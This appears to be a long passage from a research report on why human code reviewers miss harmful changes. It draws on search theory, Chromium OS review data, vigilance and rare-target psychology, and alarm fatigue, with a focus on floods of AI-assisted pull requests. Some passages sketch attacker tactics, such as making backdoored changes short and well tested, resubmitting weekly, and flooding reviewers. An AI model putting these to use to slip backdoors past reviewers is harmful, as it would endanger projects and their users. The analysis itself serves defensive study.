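The exponential formula comes from search theory, which US Navy researchers developed during the Second World War to help planes and ships find enemy submarines. Koopman (1957) completed *The Theory of Search*, a three-part public account of this work, some of which had first appeared in a confidential report.

Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, derives the formula from the way people scan an area with their eyes. Suppose each glance has a small chance *g* of recognising the target, regardless of earlier glances. The chance of missing it on all *n* glances is (1 − *g*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*ng*) when *g* is small. If a code reviewer has a one-in-twenty chance of noticing the flaw in each minute of reading, the chance of missing it for 30 minutes is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, close to the 22% in the model.

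Morse gives the example of looking for a book on a large, unsorted bookcase. The chance of finding it follows the same curve, with an effective search rate of 100 to 200 books a minute. That rate includes the time people lose checking the wrong books, much as a reviewer loses time on code that looks suspicious but is harmless. With just enough effort to cover the whole area once, a perfectly regular search would find the target for certain, while a random one would find it 63% of the time. Code review falls somewhere between the two, since a reviewer can read every line in order and still not recognise a flaw in one of them.

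Search theory also explains why skimming all 100 changes finds the harmful one more often than reading 20. Morse's rule is to put each additional bit of effort where it most increases the chance of finding the target. When every change looks equally suspicious and each extra minute helps less than the last, reviewers following this rule would spread their time evenly. The rule suits a search for a submarine, but a project mainly needs to avoid merging the harmful change, which it can do without finding it.

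### How far the model can be trusted

Exponential detection was a debatable assumption even in its original field. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered it fairly realistic for many military uses but clearly unsuitable for others, and worked out how to distribute search effort without assuming it.

For code review, the most doubtful simplification is probably that every flaw is equally hard to see. If half of harmful changes are instead fairly obvious (5 replaces 20 in the formula) and half are subtle (80 replaces 20), cutting the reading time from 30 minutes to six raises the average miss rate from 34% to 61%. That is a smaller rise than the 22% to 74% found when all flaws are equally hard to see. But for subtle flaws, which an attacker would choose, the miss rate rises from 69% to 93%.

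Reviewers differ too. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) report that in their earlier experiment, changing the size of inspection teams and the number of sessions did not significantly affect the share of defects found. Much of the variation remained unexplained, and they suspected it came from the particular reviewers, authors and pieces of code.

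The formula also assumes that each minute of review has the same chance of catching bad code, regardless of the minutes before it. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a function is dangerous won't notice it even after an hour. And someone opening an unfamiliar change may need ten minutes to understand what it does, so a six-minute review would be even less likely to catch bad code than the formula implies. On the other hand, people may search more efficiently when they know that time is short. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search*, a 2005 paper on military target-spotting, reports that the average time to detect a target is shorter under a time limit than without one.

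When several changes are harmful, the chance that at least one gets in depends on whether the reviewer's misses are independent. If five of the 20 changes are harmful and the reviewer has an independent 22% chance of missing each, at least one gets in 72% of the time. Catching one would probably lead the reviewer to reject the others if all five came from the same account. But if all five use a trick the reviewer has never seen, the reviewer could easily miss every one.

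Assuming random selection and a single attempt favours the defender. An attacker can make a harmful change short, useful and well tested so that the reviewer is more likely to pick it. If it is always among the 20, the reviewer merges it 22% of the time instead of 4.5%. The attacker can also resubmit. Suppose the project closes its unread changes every Friday and the attacker tries again each week, switching accounts if one is blocked. If selection is random, the attacker would need about 22 weeks on average to get a harmful change merged. If the reviewer skims all 100 changes instead, one or two attempts would usually be enough.

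### Reviewing load and missed flaws in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) provides some of the most relevant evidence on whether people who review a lot miss more security flaws. It is a case-control study of Chromium OS, the open source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. Medical researchers use this design to compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, looking back for differences in their pasts. From 404,878 review requests between 2011 and 2019, Paul and colleagues identified 516 reviews that caught a security defect. They also traced known security bugs back to another 374 reviews in which the reviewers had approved the faulty change.

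The researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for security-related words and the missed ones through the project's bug tracker. Neither method finds everything, so these numbers don't mean that reviewers miss 42% of security defects. The comparison can only show how the two groups of reviews differ.

Reviewers who had done more reviews on the project were less likely to catch the defect, although the researchers had expected experience to help. The odds ratio was 0.99, so each additional past review was associated with roughly 1% lower odds of catching it. That difference is tiny for a single review, but it adds up over counts that ranged from zero to several hundred.

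Paul and colleagues suggest three explanations. People who review a lot may become less cautious, which the researchers call review fatigue. They may have less time for each review, since reviewing is a secondary duty on most projects. Or finding security flaws may take special skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Fatigue and haste would support the overload argument, but a lack of security skills wouldn't, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

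The review count also covers a reviewer's whole history on the project rather than their recent load, so someone with 500 past reviews may have missed the flaw in a quiet week. Reviewing experience correlated so closely with coding experience that the researchers kept only one of the two in their model. The result may therefore partly reflect seniority, and senior people may get the hardest changes to review. Familiarity with the code did seem to help, since reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it.

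Longer reviews also caught more, but this isn't direct support for the model because the study measured the time from the start of a review until someone merged or abandoned the change. A review that stayed open for a week might have included only ten minutes of reading.

The clearest finding is that some kinds of flaw are much harder to catch than others. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, but only 9 of 81 cases where the program failed to check its input properly. The researchers collected the two groups differently, which could explain some of the gap. Still, they found that reviewers did well when a few lines of code revealed the problem, and badly when finding it required running the code or understanding much more of the program. More time per change might help reviewers understand the program, but it won't help much if they never run the code.

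### A few people do most of the reviewing

An average load can hide how much the busiest reviewers have to read. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, examined five large open source projects, including Rust and Kubernetes. The top 20% of reviewers did 75% to 84% of the reviews. Depending on the project, the median reviewer took part in one or two reviews a week, and the reviewer at the 95th percentile in 11 to 24.

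Other counts are similar. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites a survey of 88 core developers at Mozilla, most of whom reviewed fewer than five patches a week, while 4% reviewed more than 21. According to *Code Review as Decision-Making*, the median at Google is four reviews a week. The model's 20 changes a week is therefore a realistic load for a project's busiest reviewers, but 100 is far above what these studies describe as typical, even for them.

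The 600 minutes are probably generous. *ReviewRanker* cites averages of about four hours of code review a week for Microsoft developers and five for open source developers. With 300 minutes a week, the reviewer in the model would miss the harmful change 47% of the time when 20 changes arrive and 86% when 100 do.

Spreading reviews more evenly can leave more files that few developers know well. Hajari and colleagues simulated a Microsoft tool that suggests knowledgeable reviewers with few open reviews. It reduced their measure of workload concentration by 11%, but the number of files that at most one active developer knew well rose by 46%, because more reviews went to people who were less committed to the project. Their own version reduced concentration by 12% and the number of such files by 28%. The simulations replayed old reviews with one reviewer swapped, so they don't show whether the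 new reviewers would have caught more flaws.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that Microsoft shortened its reviews by taking workload into account, but Ericsson reversed a similar experiment after it failed. A project like XZ Utils, with one overworked maintainer, has nobody else to give the reviews to.

### How fast people can read code

Advice on reading speed goes back at least to Fagan, who suggested that inspectors prepare at 125 lines an hour and then go through the code together at 150. These were conservative figures for planning work on systems software, not speed limits. In the same paper, Fagan described a team at the insurer Aetna that inspected the code of a business application at 539 lines an hour. The team's design and code inspections together found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of six months' use. Bell Labs later based its own guidelines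 on its records, which covered several hundred inspections in *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) and more than 900 in *Statistical Quality Control Applied to Code Inspection* (1990).

The more recent advice to stay below 400 or 500 lines an hour comes from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the study, which covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers. The company that analysed the data also made the review tool they used. Faster reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines. The article suggests that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the figures would look much the same if reviewers went quickly through simple code because it had little wrong with it.

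Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, offer better evidence that speed itself matters. They analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs and found that review speed affected the share of defects removed even after they accounted for the developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects, so they may still have missed nearly half. The data came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work, so the recommended speed may be too fast for a maintainer reading a stranger's code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) uses data from courses in the same method.

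In the study of Java repositories described earlier, the median change with agent support was 93 lines long. At the model's reading time of 30 minutes, a reviewer would cover 186 lines an hour, just within Kemerer and Paulk's recommended rate. At six minutes, the reviewer would cover 930 lines an hour, close to the speed at which AgileConnection doubts that anyone is really reading.

### Applying older studies to AI-written code

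The Chromium OS data and the reading-speed studies all predate coding agents. The reviewers were mostly reading code that a person had written and could explain, and most of the flaws were presumably honest mistakes. These studies don't show whether 200 lines an hour is too fast for generated code that its contributor doesn't understand, or unnecessarily slow for generated code that is mostly routine. They also don't show how well a reviewer would do with 100 changes a week.

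AI also changes how long a review takes, possibly in both directions. People told the Linux Foundation that AI tools cut their review time by 40%. If that is accurate and review quality doesn't suffer, the 20 in the model's formula would fall to 12, and a reviewer skimming 100 changes would miss the harmful one 61% of the time instead of 74%. But *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but no more serious ones. It also cites evidence that AI-generated contributions need more rounds of review than human ones, which would use up part of the time saved.

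Reviewers were overloaded before coding agents existed. Kamalı and colleagues point out that popular projects already had dozens of open pull requests to sort through in the 2010s. None of the studies of load described here randomly gave some reviewers more to read than others and then counted the known flaws they missed. Without such an experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of a heavy workload from the effects of the reviewer's seniority, the difficulty of the code and the kinds of flaw in it.

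## Attention over time and the missing of rare targets

In the model of a reviewer with 600 minutes a week, attention never fades, and a harmful change given the same reading time is as easy to spot among 100 changes as among 20. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt both assumptions, mostly by asking people to watch screens or search pictures for targets.

People watching for occasional targets detect fewer of them as time passes, which is called the vigilance decrement. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Either effect can occur without the other, since a person can miss rare targets from the first minute of a task, or get steadily worse at finding common ones. The two effects also need different remedies, because a break might restore a reviewer's attention, but harmful changes will be just as rare afterwards.

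### Mackworth's clock task

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he designed to imitate their work. For two hours, observers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Detection dropped steeply during the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

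According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A phone call provides little rest, so fatigue was probably not the only cause.

How soon the decline starts depends heavily on the task. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends that other researchers use a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8. Participants' detection rate falls within three minutes.

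### Three explanations for the decline

Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about why observers detect fewer targets over time. Observers might become worse at recognising targets (lower sensitivity) or want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Or they might stop paying attention for a while because they daydream, look away or doze off.

| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | Obvious targets |
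|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | Fall | Rise | Mostly still caught |
| Stricter criterion | Fall | Fall | Mostly still caught |
| Attention leaves the task | Fall | Fall | Missed along with the rest |

Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions about why detection declines over time. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, and Jane Mackworth and Taylor to lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate note the irony that the hit rate never fell in Broadbent and Gregory's study. The two papers' tasks also differed in pace, and in the 1970s Parasuraman concluded that this partly explained the disagreement. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when items arrived quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, and not always then. The criterion became stricter under nearly all conditions.

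Researchers later leaned towards a loss of sensitivity as the explanation. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority, including many that Parasuraman's rule didn't cover. But Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these declines could be artefacts, because observers in modern vigilance tasks raise hardly any false alarms.

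Here is a hypothetical example of how this can mislead. An observer catches 80% of targets and raises a false alarm on one harmless item in 1,000, so 500 harmless items will probably produce no false alarms. Later the observer becomes stricter, catches 60% of targets and raises even fewer false alarms, so the count is probably zero again. *d′* can't be calculated from a rate of zero, and a common fix is to replace zero errors with half an error, here 0.5 out of 500. Measured *d′* then falls from 3.9 to 3.3, although the observer's true sensitivity hasn't changed.

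Thomson and colleagues tested their objection by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. One group also saw occasional lures, words for other creatures, which produced enough false alarms to measure properly. When they compared responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity no longer declined. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree on that point.

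Lapses of attention can create a similar illusion. The reviewer in the report's opening example caught 80% of harmful changes and objected to 10% of harmless ones, for a *d′* of 2.1. If the reviewer stops paying attention for half of the changes and approves them all, hits fall to 40% and false alarms to 5%. Measured *d′* drops to 1.4 and the criterion looks stricter, even though the reviewer judged the changes they read as well as before.

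Some researchers now distinguish between the explanations by using targets that range from faint to obvious, because an observer who misses even the obvious ones probably wasn't paying attention. The first analysis of this kind found evidence for all three explanations. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later analyses have consistently supported only two, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be a mistake to rule out real losses of sensitivity in every situation, and they doubt that any single explanation will cover all the evidence.

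If the later analyses are right, a reviewer mostly keeps the ability to recognise bad code through a long session. That would be fairly good news for projects, since a pause or an interruption can restore attention much faster than training can improve skill.

### Missing what is rare

Research on rare targets grew out of concern about radiologists and airport baggage screeners, who may see hundreds of harmless images for each one that matters. In the best-known result, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (recounted in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

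Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. Similarly, a maintainer who hasn't seen a malicious pull request in years might stop reading after the first few files, or notice a strange line and assume there is a good reason for it.

The best summary of this research is a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 40% to 60% of the images contained a target and one in which 1% to 30% did. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Their criterion was stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Sensitivity did not change reliably (*g* = 0.13, interval −0.11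 to 0.37).

The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results tend to go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. They estimate that a new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from −3.50 to −0.10, so the direction is much more certain than the size. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

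A stricter criterion can be the best policy when harmful items are rare. Suppose an observer with a *d′* of 2.1 wants only to minimize errors. If half of all items are harmful, the best policy catches about 86% of them. If 1% are harmful, the best policy catches fewer than 14%, because a more suspicious observer would raise too many false alarms on the other 99%. But a merged backdoor does far more damage than a mistaken objection to harmless code. If it is 99 times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence is the same as it was at 50%. Code reviewers may drift towards minimizing errors, and so miss backdoors that a policy of minimizing harm would catch.

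### Rare attacks in network traffic and email

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, varied the rarity of targets and the pace of work in a simulated security job. Twenty-four volunteers watched columns of internet addresses for 40 minutes. New entries appeared at the top 8 or 16 times a minute, and the volunteers had three seconds to press a key if one matched an entry already in its column. Matches occurred in either 5% or 20% of updates. Six people worked under each combination of pace and rarity.

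Pace made the biggest difference. People caught 89% of matches at the slow speed and 66% at the fast one. They caught 83% when matches were common and 72% when they were rare. They did worst when matches were rare and the pace was fast, catching 56%. When matches were rare but the pace was slow, they did about as well as when matches were common, though the interaction between pace and rarity fell just short of statistical significance. The average catch rate stayed around 80% for half an hour, then fell to 69% in the last ten minutes.

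Some of these percentages are based on very few matches. In the slow condition with rare matches, six people saw a total of 24 matches in each ten-minute period, so the final drop from 96% to 75% is only five extra misses. Detection rates alone also can't show whether people became less sensitive to matches, more reluctant to report them, or distracted. Still, the pace result is relevant to floods of pull requests because it suggests that rare targets are most dangerous when people also have too little time. Sawyer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for security teams and warn that attackers could exploit it.

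Email is closer to code review, since people usually open it at their own speed and have to judge what a message means. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails containing sensitive personal information in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group (3, 15 or 60 attacks per person). They were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so it dropped faster as attacks became very rare.

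*Phishing psychology* (2019), by the security company Kaspersky, gives the sample as 33 students. If the groups were of equal size, the 1% group saw only 33 attacks in total, so a few people having a bad day could have changed the result considerably.

A larger attempt to confirm the finding failed. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails, and more of them, with attack rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Sensitivity, criterion and miss rate did not differ significantly between the groups. The study is a master's thesis and did not account for how well participants knew English, so it doesn't refute the earlier experiment, but it leaves the evidence for a low-prevalence effect in email much weaker than the evidence from picture searches.

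*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020), a review of research on online deception, cites a comparison between countries that is consistent with Sawyer and Hancock's finding. People in countries with more spam were 59% less likely to click on it. Such countries differ in many other respects, so rarity may not be the reason. The review also describes how, if the effect is real, a better automated filter makes the remaining attacks rarer and each of them more likely to fool someone.

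### Whether a flood makes rarity worse

Harmless pull requests lower the prevalence of harmful ones. In the previous section's model, one harmful change among 20 is a prevalence of 5%, and one among 100 is 1%. An attacker who floods a project with harmless changes might therefore make reviewers less suspicious as well as busier.

How much this would matter depends on how the effect changes at very low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship, in which each percentage point of difference in prevalence added about 0.05 standard deviations to the shift in criterion. By that estimate, going from 5% to 1% adds only about 0.2 standard deviations, and going from 1% to one in 1,000 adds almost nothing. If accuracy instead follows the logarithm of prevalence, as Sawyer and Hancock found, each tenfold drop in prevalence lowers accuracy by about the same amount, however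 rare the targets already are.

The meta-analysis can't settle this, because most of its low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of images and none went below 1%. If the straight line is closer to the truth, most of the increase in misses caused by rarity happens long before a flood begins. Rarity would then help explain why ordinary review is poor at catching deliberate flaws, but it would add little to the case that volume makes review worse.

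A flood of low-quality code has a different effect from a flood of harmless code. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests are poor, so maintainers on those projects often object to changes. But dangerous flaws in changes that otherwise look good remain rare. Frequent objections to sloppy work might keep reviewers generally suspicious, or might teach them that bad code looks sloppy. Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searched for several kinds of target at once. Offering more money for the rare ones reduced the low-prevalence effect, which suggests that people can neglect a rare kind of target even while finding many others.

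### Two opposite effects of feedback

Feedback was among the few things that helped Mackworth's observers, and a large experiment supports that finding. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested 595 students on a nine-minute task. Characters flashed on a screen for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second, and students pressed a key when they saw a zero among Ds and backward Ds. Each of the five blocks had 90 characters, 15 of them zeros. After each block, all students got a ten-second pause, and about half also saw their score for that block.

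Among students who did not see their scores, *d′* fell by 0.17 per block, compared with only 0.03 among those who did. The students who saw their scores also did better overall. Part of the benefit came right after the first score appeared, when their performance improved while the other group's got worse.

Robison and colleagues use this to argue against the theory that watching drains a limited mental reserve that only rest can refill. Under that theory, feedback might make people try harder throughout, but they should still decline at the same rate. The result fits better with the idea that people gradually shift their attention to other thoughts and that a score gives them a reason not to. Earlier studies found that false feedback also helped, which is consistent with this idea because false feedback can motivate people without teaching them anything accurate. But several other studies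 found no benefit from feedback, so it doesn't reliably prevent the decline.

In research on rare targets, feedback seems to make people more reluctant to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a stricter criterion was about 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. The likely reason is that nearly all of the feedback confirms there was nothing to find, so after a few hundred images people expect the next one to be empty too.

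The two findings are compatible. Robison and colleagues measured whether performance fell over nine minutes while targets stayed at 17% of items, whereas the meta-analysis measured how far the criterion moved when targets became rarer. Feedback could both keep people awake and teach them that targets are unusual.

The timing of feedback may also matter. A summary after each block gives much less detail about how rare targets are than feedback on every item does. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that such summaries enlarge the low-prevalence effect, but all six relevant estimates came from a single publication.

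Robison and colleagues' scoring method may also have helped. They subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, so a student lost almost seven points for missing one of the 15 zeros, but only a little over one point for a false alarm on one of the 75 other characters. A student who never pressed the key would have scored zero. If the score had been the percentage of correct answers, the same student would have scored 83% and might have seen little reason to change. Nobody seems to have tested whether this difference in scoring explains the conflicting results, but it suggests that feedback about missed targets is safer than feedback about overall accuracy.

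Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 breast X-rays, 20 of which contained one. After each block of X-rays, they told a third of the participants that they were missing around 40% of the cancers, regardless of how they had done. This group missed significantly fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but also raised more false alarms, and was no better at telling X-rays with cancer from those without. In a second experiment, false feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses.

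In a later experiment, explaining why the search mattered medically also reduced misses. Mackworth had found that urging people to pay attention did not reduce the vigilance decrement, so misses of rare targets and the vigilance decrement may respond differently to similar encouragement.

### When people start calling more things targets

When targets become rarer and people get no feedback, they sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a target. Levari and colleagues named this effect prevalence-induced concept change. For instance, someone sorting coloured dots may start calling purplish dots blue once blue ones become scarce. Levari and colleagues showed the effect in tasks where people judged items one at a time and the items varied gradually from one category to another.

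Lyu and colleagues found that feedback could determine which effect appeared. People's idea of the target widened without feedback, but they became stricter when they received it, as in the low-prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" without learning whether they are right begin to suspect that they are missing something, while those who receive feedback know that most of their "no" answers were correct.

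People broaden their definition of a target less reliably in search tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe two recent studies, one on spotting road hazards and one on finding cancerous blood cells, in which removing feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but did not reliably make them more lenient. In the blood-cell study, this was true of both experts and novices.

Some judgements in code review, like those about the coloured dots, are matters of degree, such as whether a function is too complicated or a variable name is unclear. A reviewer who rarely sees serious problems might start objecting to smaller ones. This would waste contributors' time without necessarily helping to catch an attacker. A hidden backdoor is a different kind of problem from an unclear name, so a reviewer could become much fussier about names and still approve the backdoor.

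### How much carries over to code review

Most vigilance tasks use brief signals, whereas a diff stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished, and this difference probably matters a great deal. In Mackworth's clock test, the hand's double jump lasted only a moment, so an observer who looked away missed it. Klein and Feltmate recount that by 1971 Broadbent had concluded from the existing research that detection doesn't decline over time when signals stay in view. A reviewer can also reread a confusing line, take a break, or leave a difficult change until the morning.

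Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the vigilance decrement may not occur when professionals read mammograms, perhaps because they care about the outcome. Maintainers generally care about their projects too, so a steady decline in vigilance over a review session is the least certain of the laboratory predictions. It is most plausible when a maintainer tries to clear a long queue without breaks and with little time for each change.

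Code review also requires more reasoning than vigilance tasks do. Even the tasks that researchers classify as "cognitive" mostly involve recognising letters or digits. A reviewer has to work out what unfamiliar code does, and may miss a flaw despite paying perfect attention. Such a reviewer has low sensitivity from the start, and neither rest nor a lower criterion would help much. Reviewers in the Chromium OS study likewise missed most flaws that required an understanding of the wider program.

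The low-prevalence effect is more likely to carry over to code review, because it doesn't depend on brief signals or an imposed pace. People in search experiments often decide when to stop looking, just as reviewers do. Some misses in those experiments happen because people press the "nothing there" key out of habit, and such slips are less likely when merging a change takes several steps. But quitting early and explaining away suspicious evidence are at least as easy with code as with pictures. The conflicting results of the email experiments are a reason for caution, since email also involves reading and judgement.

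Feedback in code review is patchy, which makes its effect on reviewers hard to predict. When a reviewer wrongly objects to a harmless change, the contributor will often explain the mistake within a day. But a harmful change that gets approved may not cause visible trouble for years, if ever, and until it does, the approval looks correct. Reviewers therefore hear about their false alarms and seldom about their misses, which should make them less willing to object. However, Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the tendency to miss rare targets compared with jobs where feedback is scarce, so this tendency could also be weaker in code review.

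Some of the methods that reduced the low-prevalence effect in experiments would be easy to try in code review. Having two people search the same image helped, and many companies already ask for two approvals on sensitive code. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback also made people more willing to report a target for a while afterwards, which is part of the reasoning behind planting known flaws among real changes.

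### An experiment on reviewers

Researchers could test these predictions by varying how many harmful changes experienced reviewers see. Each reviewer would read 100 changes for six minutes each, the same ten hours as in the model. Half the reviewers would get one harmful change, and the other half would get that same change plus 19 other harmful ones. Keeping the reading time fixed would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of haste. Comparing how often each group catches the shared change would ensure that the result doesn't depend on one group getting easier flaws.

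If rarity raised the miss rate for that change from 30% to 50%, the experiment would need about 90 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This would take 1,800 hours of skilled work, which may be why nobody has done it. Using sets of 20 changes, with either one or ten harmful, would reduce the work to 360 hours. But reviewers might not learn from so few changes how rare the harmful ones were, so the researchers would need to tell them or give them a practice set first.

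Reviewers would have to flag harmful changes separately from ordinary comments, because a complaint about formatting shouldn't count as catching a backdoor. Under the low-prevalence effect, the group with one harmful change should miss it more often and raise fewer false alarms. If misses rise but false alarms don't fall, lower sensitivity becomes a more likely explanation.

The same experiment could also test the effect of time on task by placing the shared change early in the session for some reviewers and late for others, and by including a few blatant flaws. Reviewers who start missing blatant flaws after several hours have probably stopped paying attention. If they miss only the subtle ones, the researchers would use false alarms to tell whether the reviewers had become less willing to flag flaws or less able to recognise them.

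Feedback would need a separate comparison, in which some reviewers learn the correct answer after every change, some after every 20 changes and some never. If the laboratory findings carry over, reviewers who get feedback after every change should be the most reluctant to mark changes as harmful when harmful changes are rare. Reviewers without feedback should be less reluctant, and might begin to mark borderline changes as harmful. Feedback that gives only the number of missed flaws would be the most useful to include, because a project could copy it.

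## Alarm fatigue from false warnings and reports

In the experiments on vigilance and rare targets, people had to notice the target by themselves. Maintainers also receive warnings about possible problems to check, from code scanners, review bots and people who report security flaws. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to warnings after many earlier ones proved false or unimportant.

Alarm fatigue has a different cause from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers had almost nothing to respond to. People with alarm fatigue have received many alarms and learned that most were worthless, so rest doesn't make them more likely to believe the next one.

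### Why good detectors still produce bad warnings

Most warnings can be wrong even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it would produce these results from 10,000 items:

| | 5% of items harmful | 0.1% of items harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 500 | 10 |
| Correct warnings | 475 | 9.5 |
| False warnings | 475 | 499.5 |
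| Share of warnings that are right | 50% | 1.9% |

The scanner raises about as many false warnings in both cases. It is right far less often in the second because there are only ten harmful items to find. In general, with a hit rate *h*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a prevalence *p*,

share of warnings that are right = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Expecting a "95% accurate" warning to be right 95% of the time is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this concept to network intrusion detection in 2000, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still describes the fallacy as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

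A stricter scanner gives a smaller share of false warnings but misses more harmful items. The scanner's *d′* is about 3.3. Under the bell-curve assumption behind that measure, if 0.1% of items were harmful, half of its warnings would be right only if it flagged no more than about one harmless item in 2,000. At that setting, it would miss half of the harmful items.

Ignoring warnings can be sensible when most of them are false. If each warning takes half an hour to check, a maintainer needs an hour to find each real problem when half of the warnings are right, and about 26 hours when 1.9% are. A maintainer with five hours a week for review might reasonably use them for something else, unless the problems are very serious.

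Doubt caused by false warnings can spread to warnings that deserve a check. Suppose a project runs one scanner that is right 2% of the time and another that is right half the time. A maintainer who skips only the first scanner's warnings is ignoring an unreliable alarm. If the two scanners' warnings look alike on the screen and the maintainer starts skipping all of them, the project also loses the benefit of the better scanner. A count of ignored warnings doesn't show whether a maintainer is skipping only the unreliable warnings or all of them, which is a problem for much of the research on alarm fatigue.

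### Nurses and bedside monitors

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) cites research in which 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms were false or clinically insignificant.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) analyzes 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. It distinguishes valid alarms, which correctly described the patient's condition, from actionable ones, which required someone to act. In intensive care, 76% of alarms were valid but only 13% were actionable, so most of the alarms that required no action were accurate. On a general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable.

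The researchers then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient had set off fewer than 30 nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes if the patient had set off 80 or more. On the ward, the corresponding times were 7.7 and 15.6 minutes.

The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill the patients were. A nurse might also have known that a restless child kept pulling a sensor loose, which would have made a slow response reasonable.

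A later study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia suggests that nurses can ignore many alarms and still respond to the important ones. According to HealthDay, researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients and recorded 11,745 alarms. Nurses took at least 10.4 minutes to respond to half of the alarms, but they reached the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average. They also responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, possibly because of ordinary tiredness.

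Other hospital research is less reassuring. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some of the studies, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

### Doctors and repeated reminders

Alerts in doctors' computer systems are closer to software warnings, because people read them and decide whether to act. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used these alerts in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* to test two possible causes of alarm fatigue, which were having too much information to sort through and growing so used to an alert that people stop noticing it.

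A study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders, such as for vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

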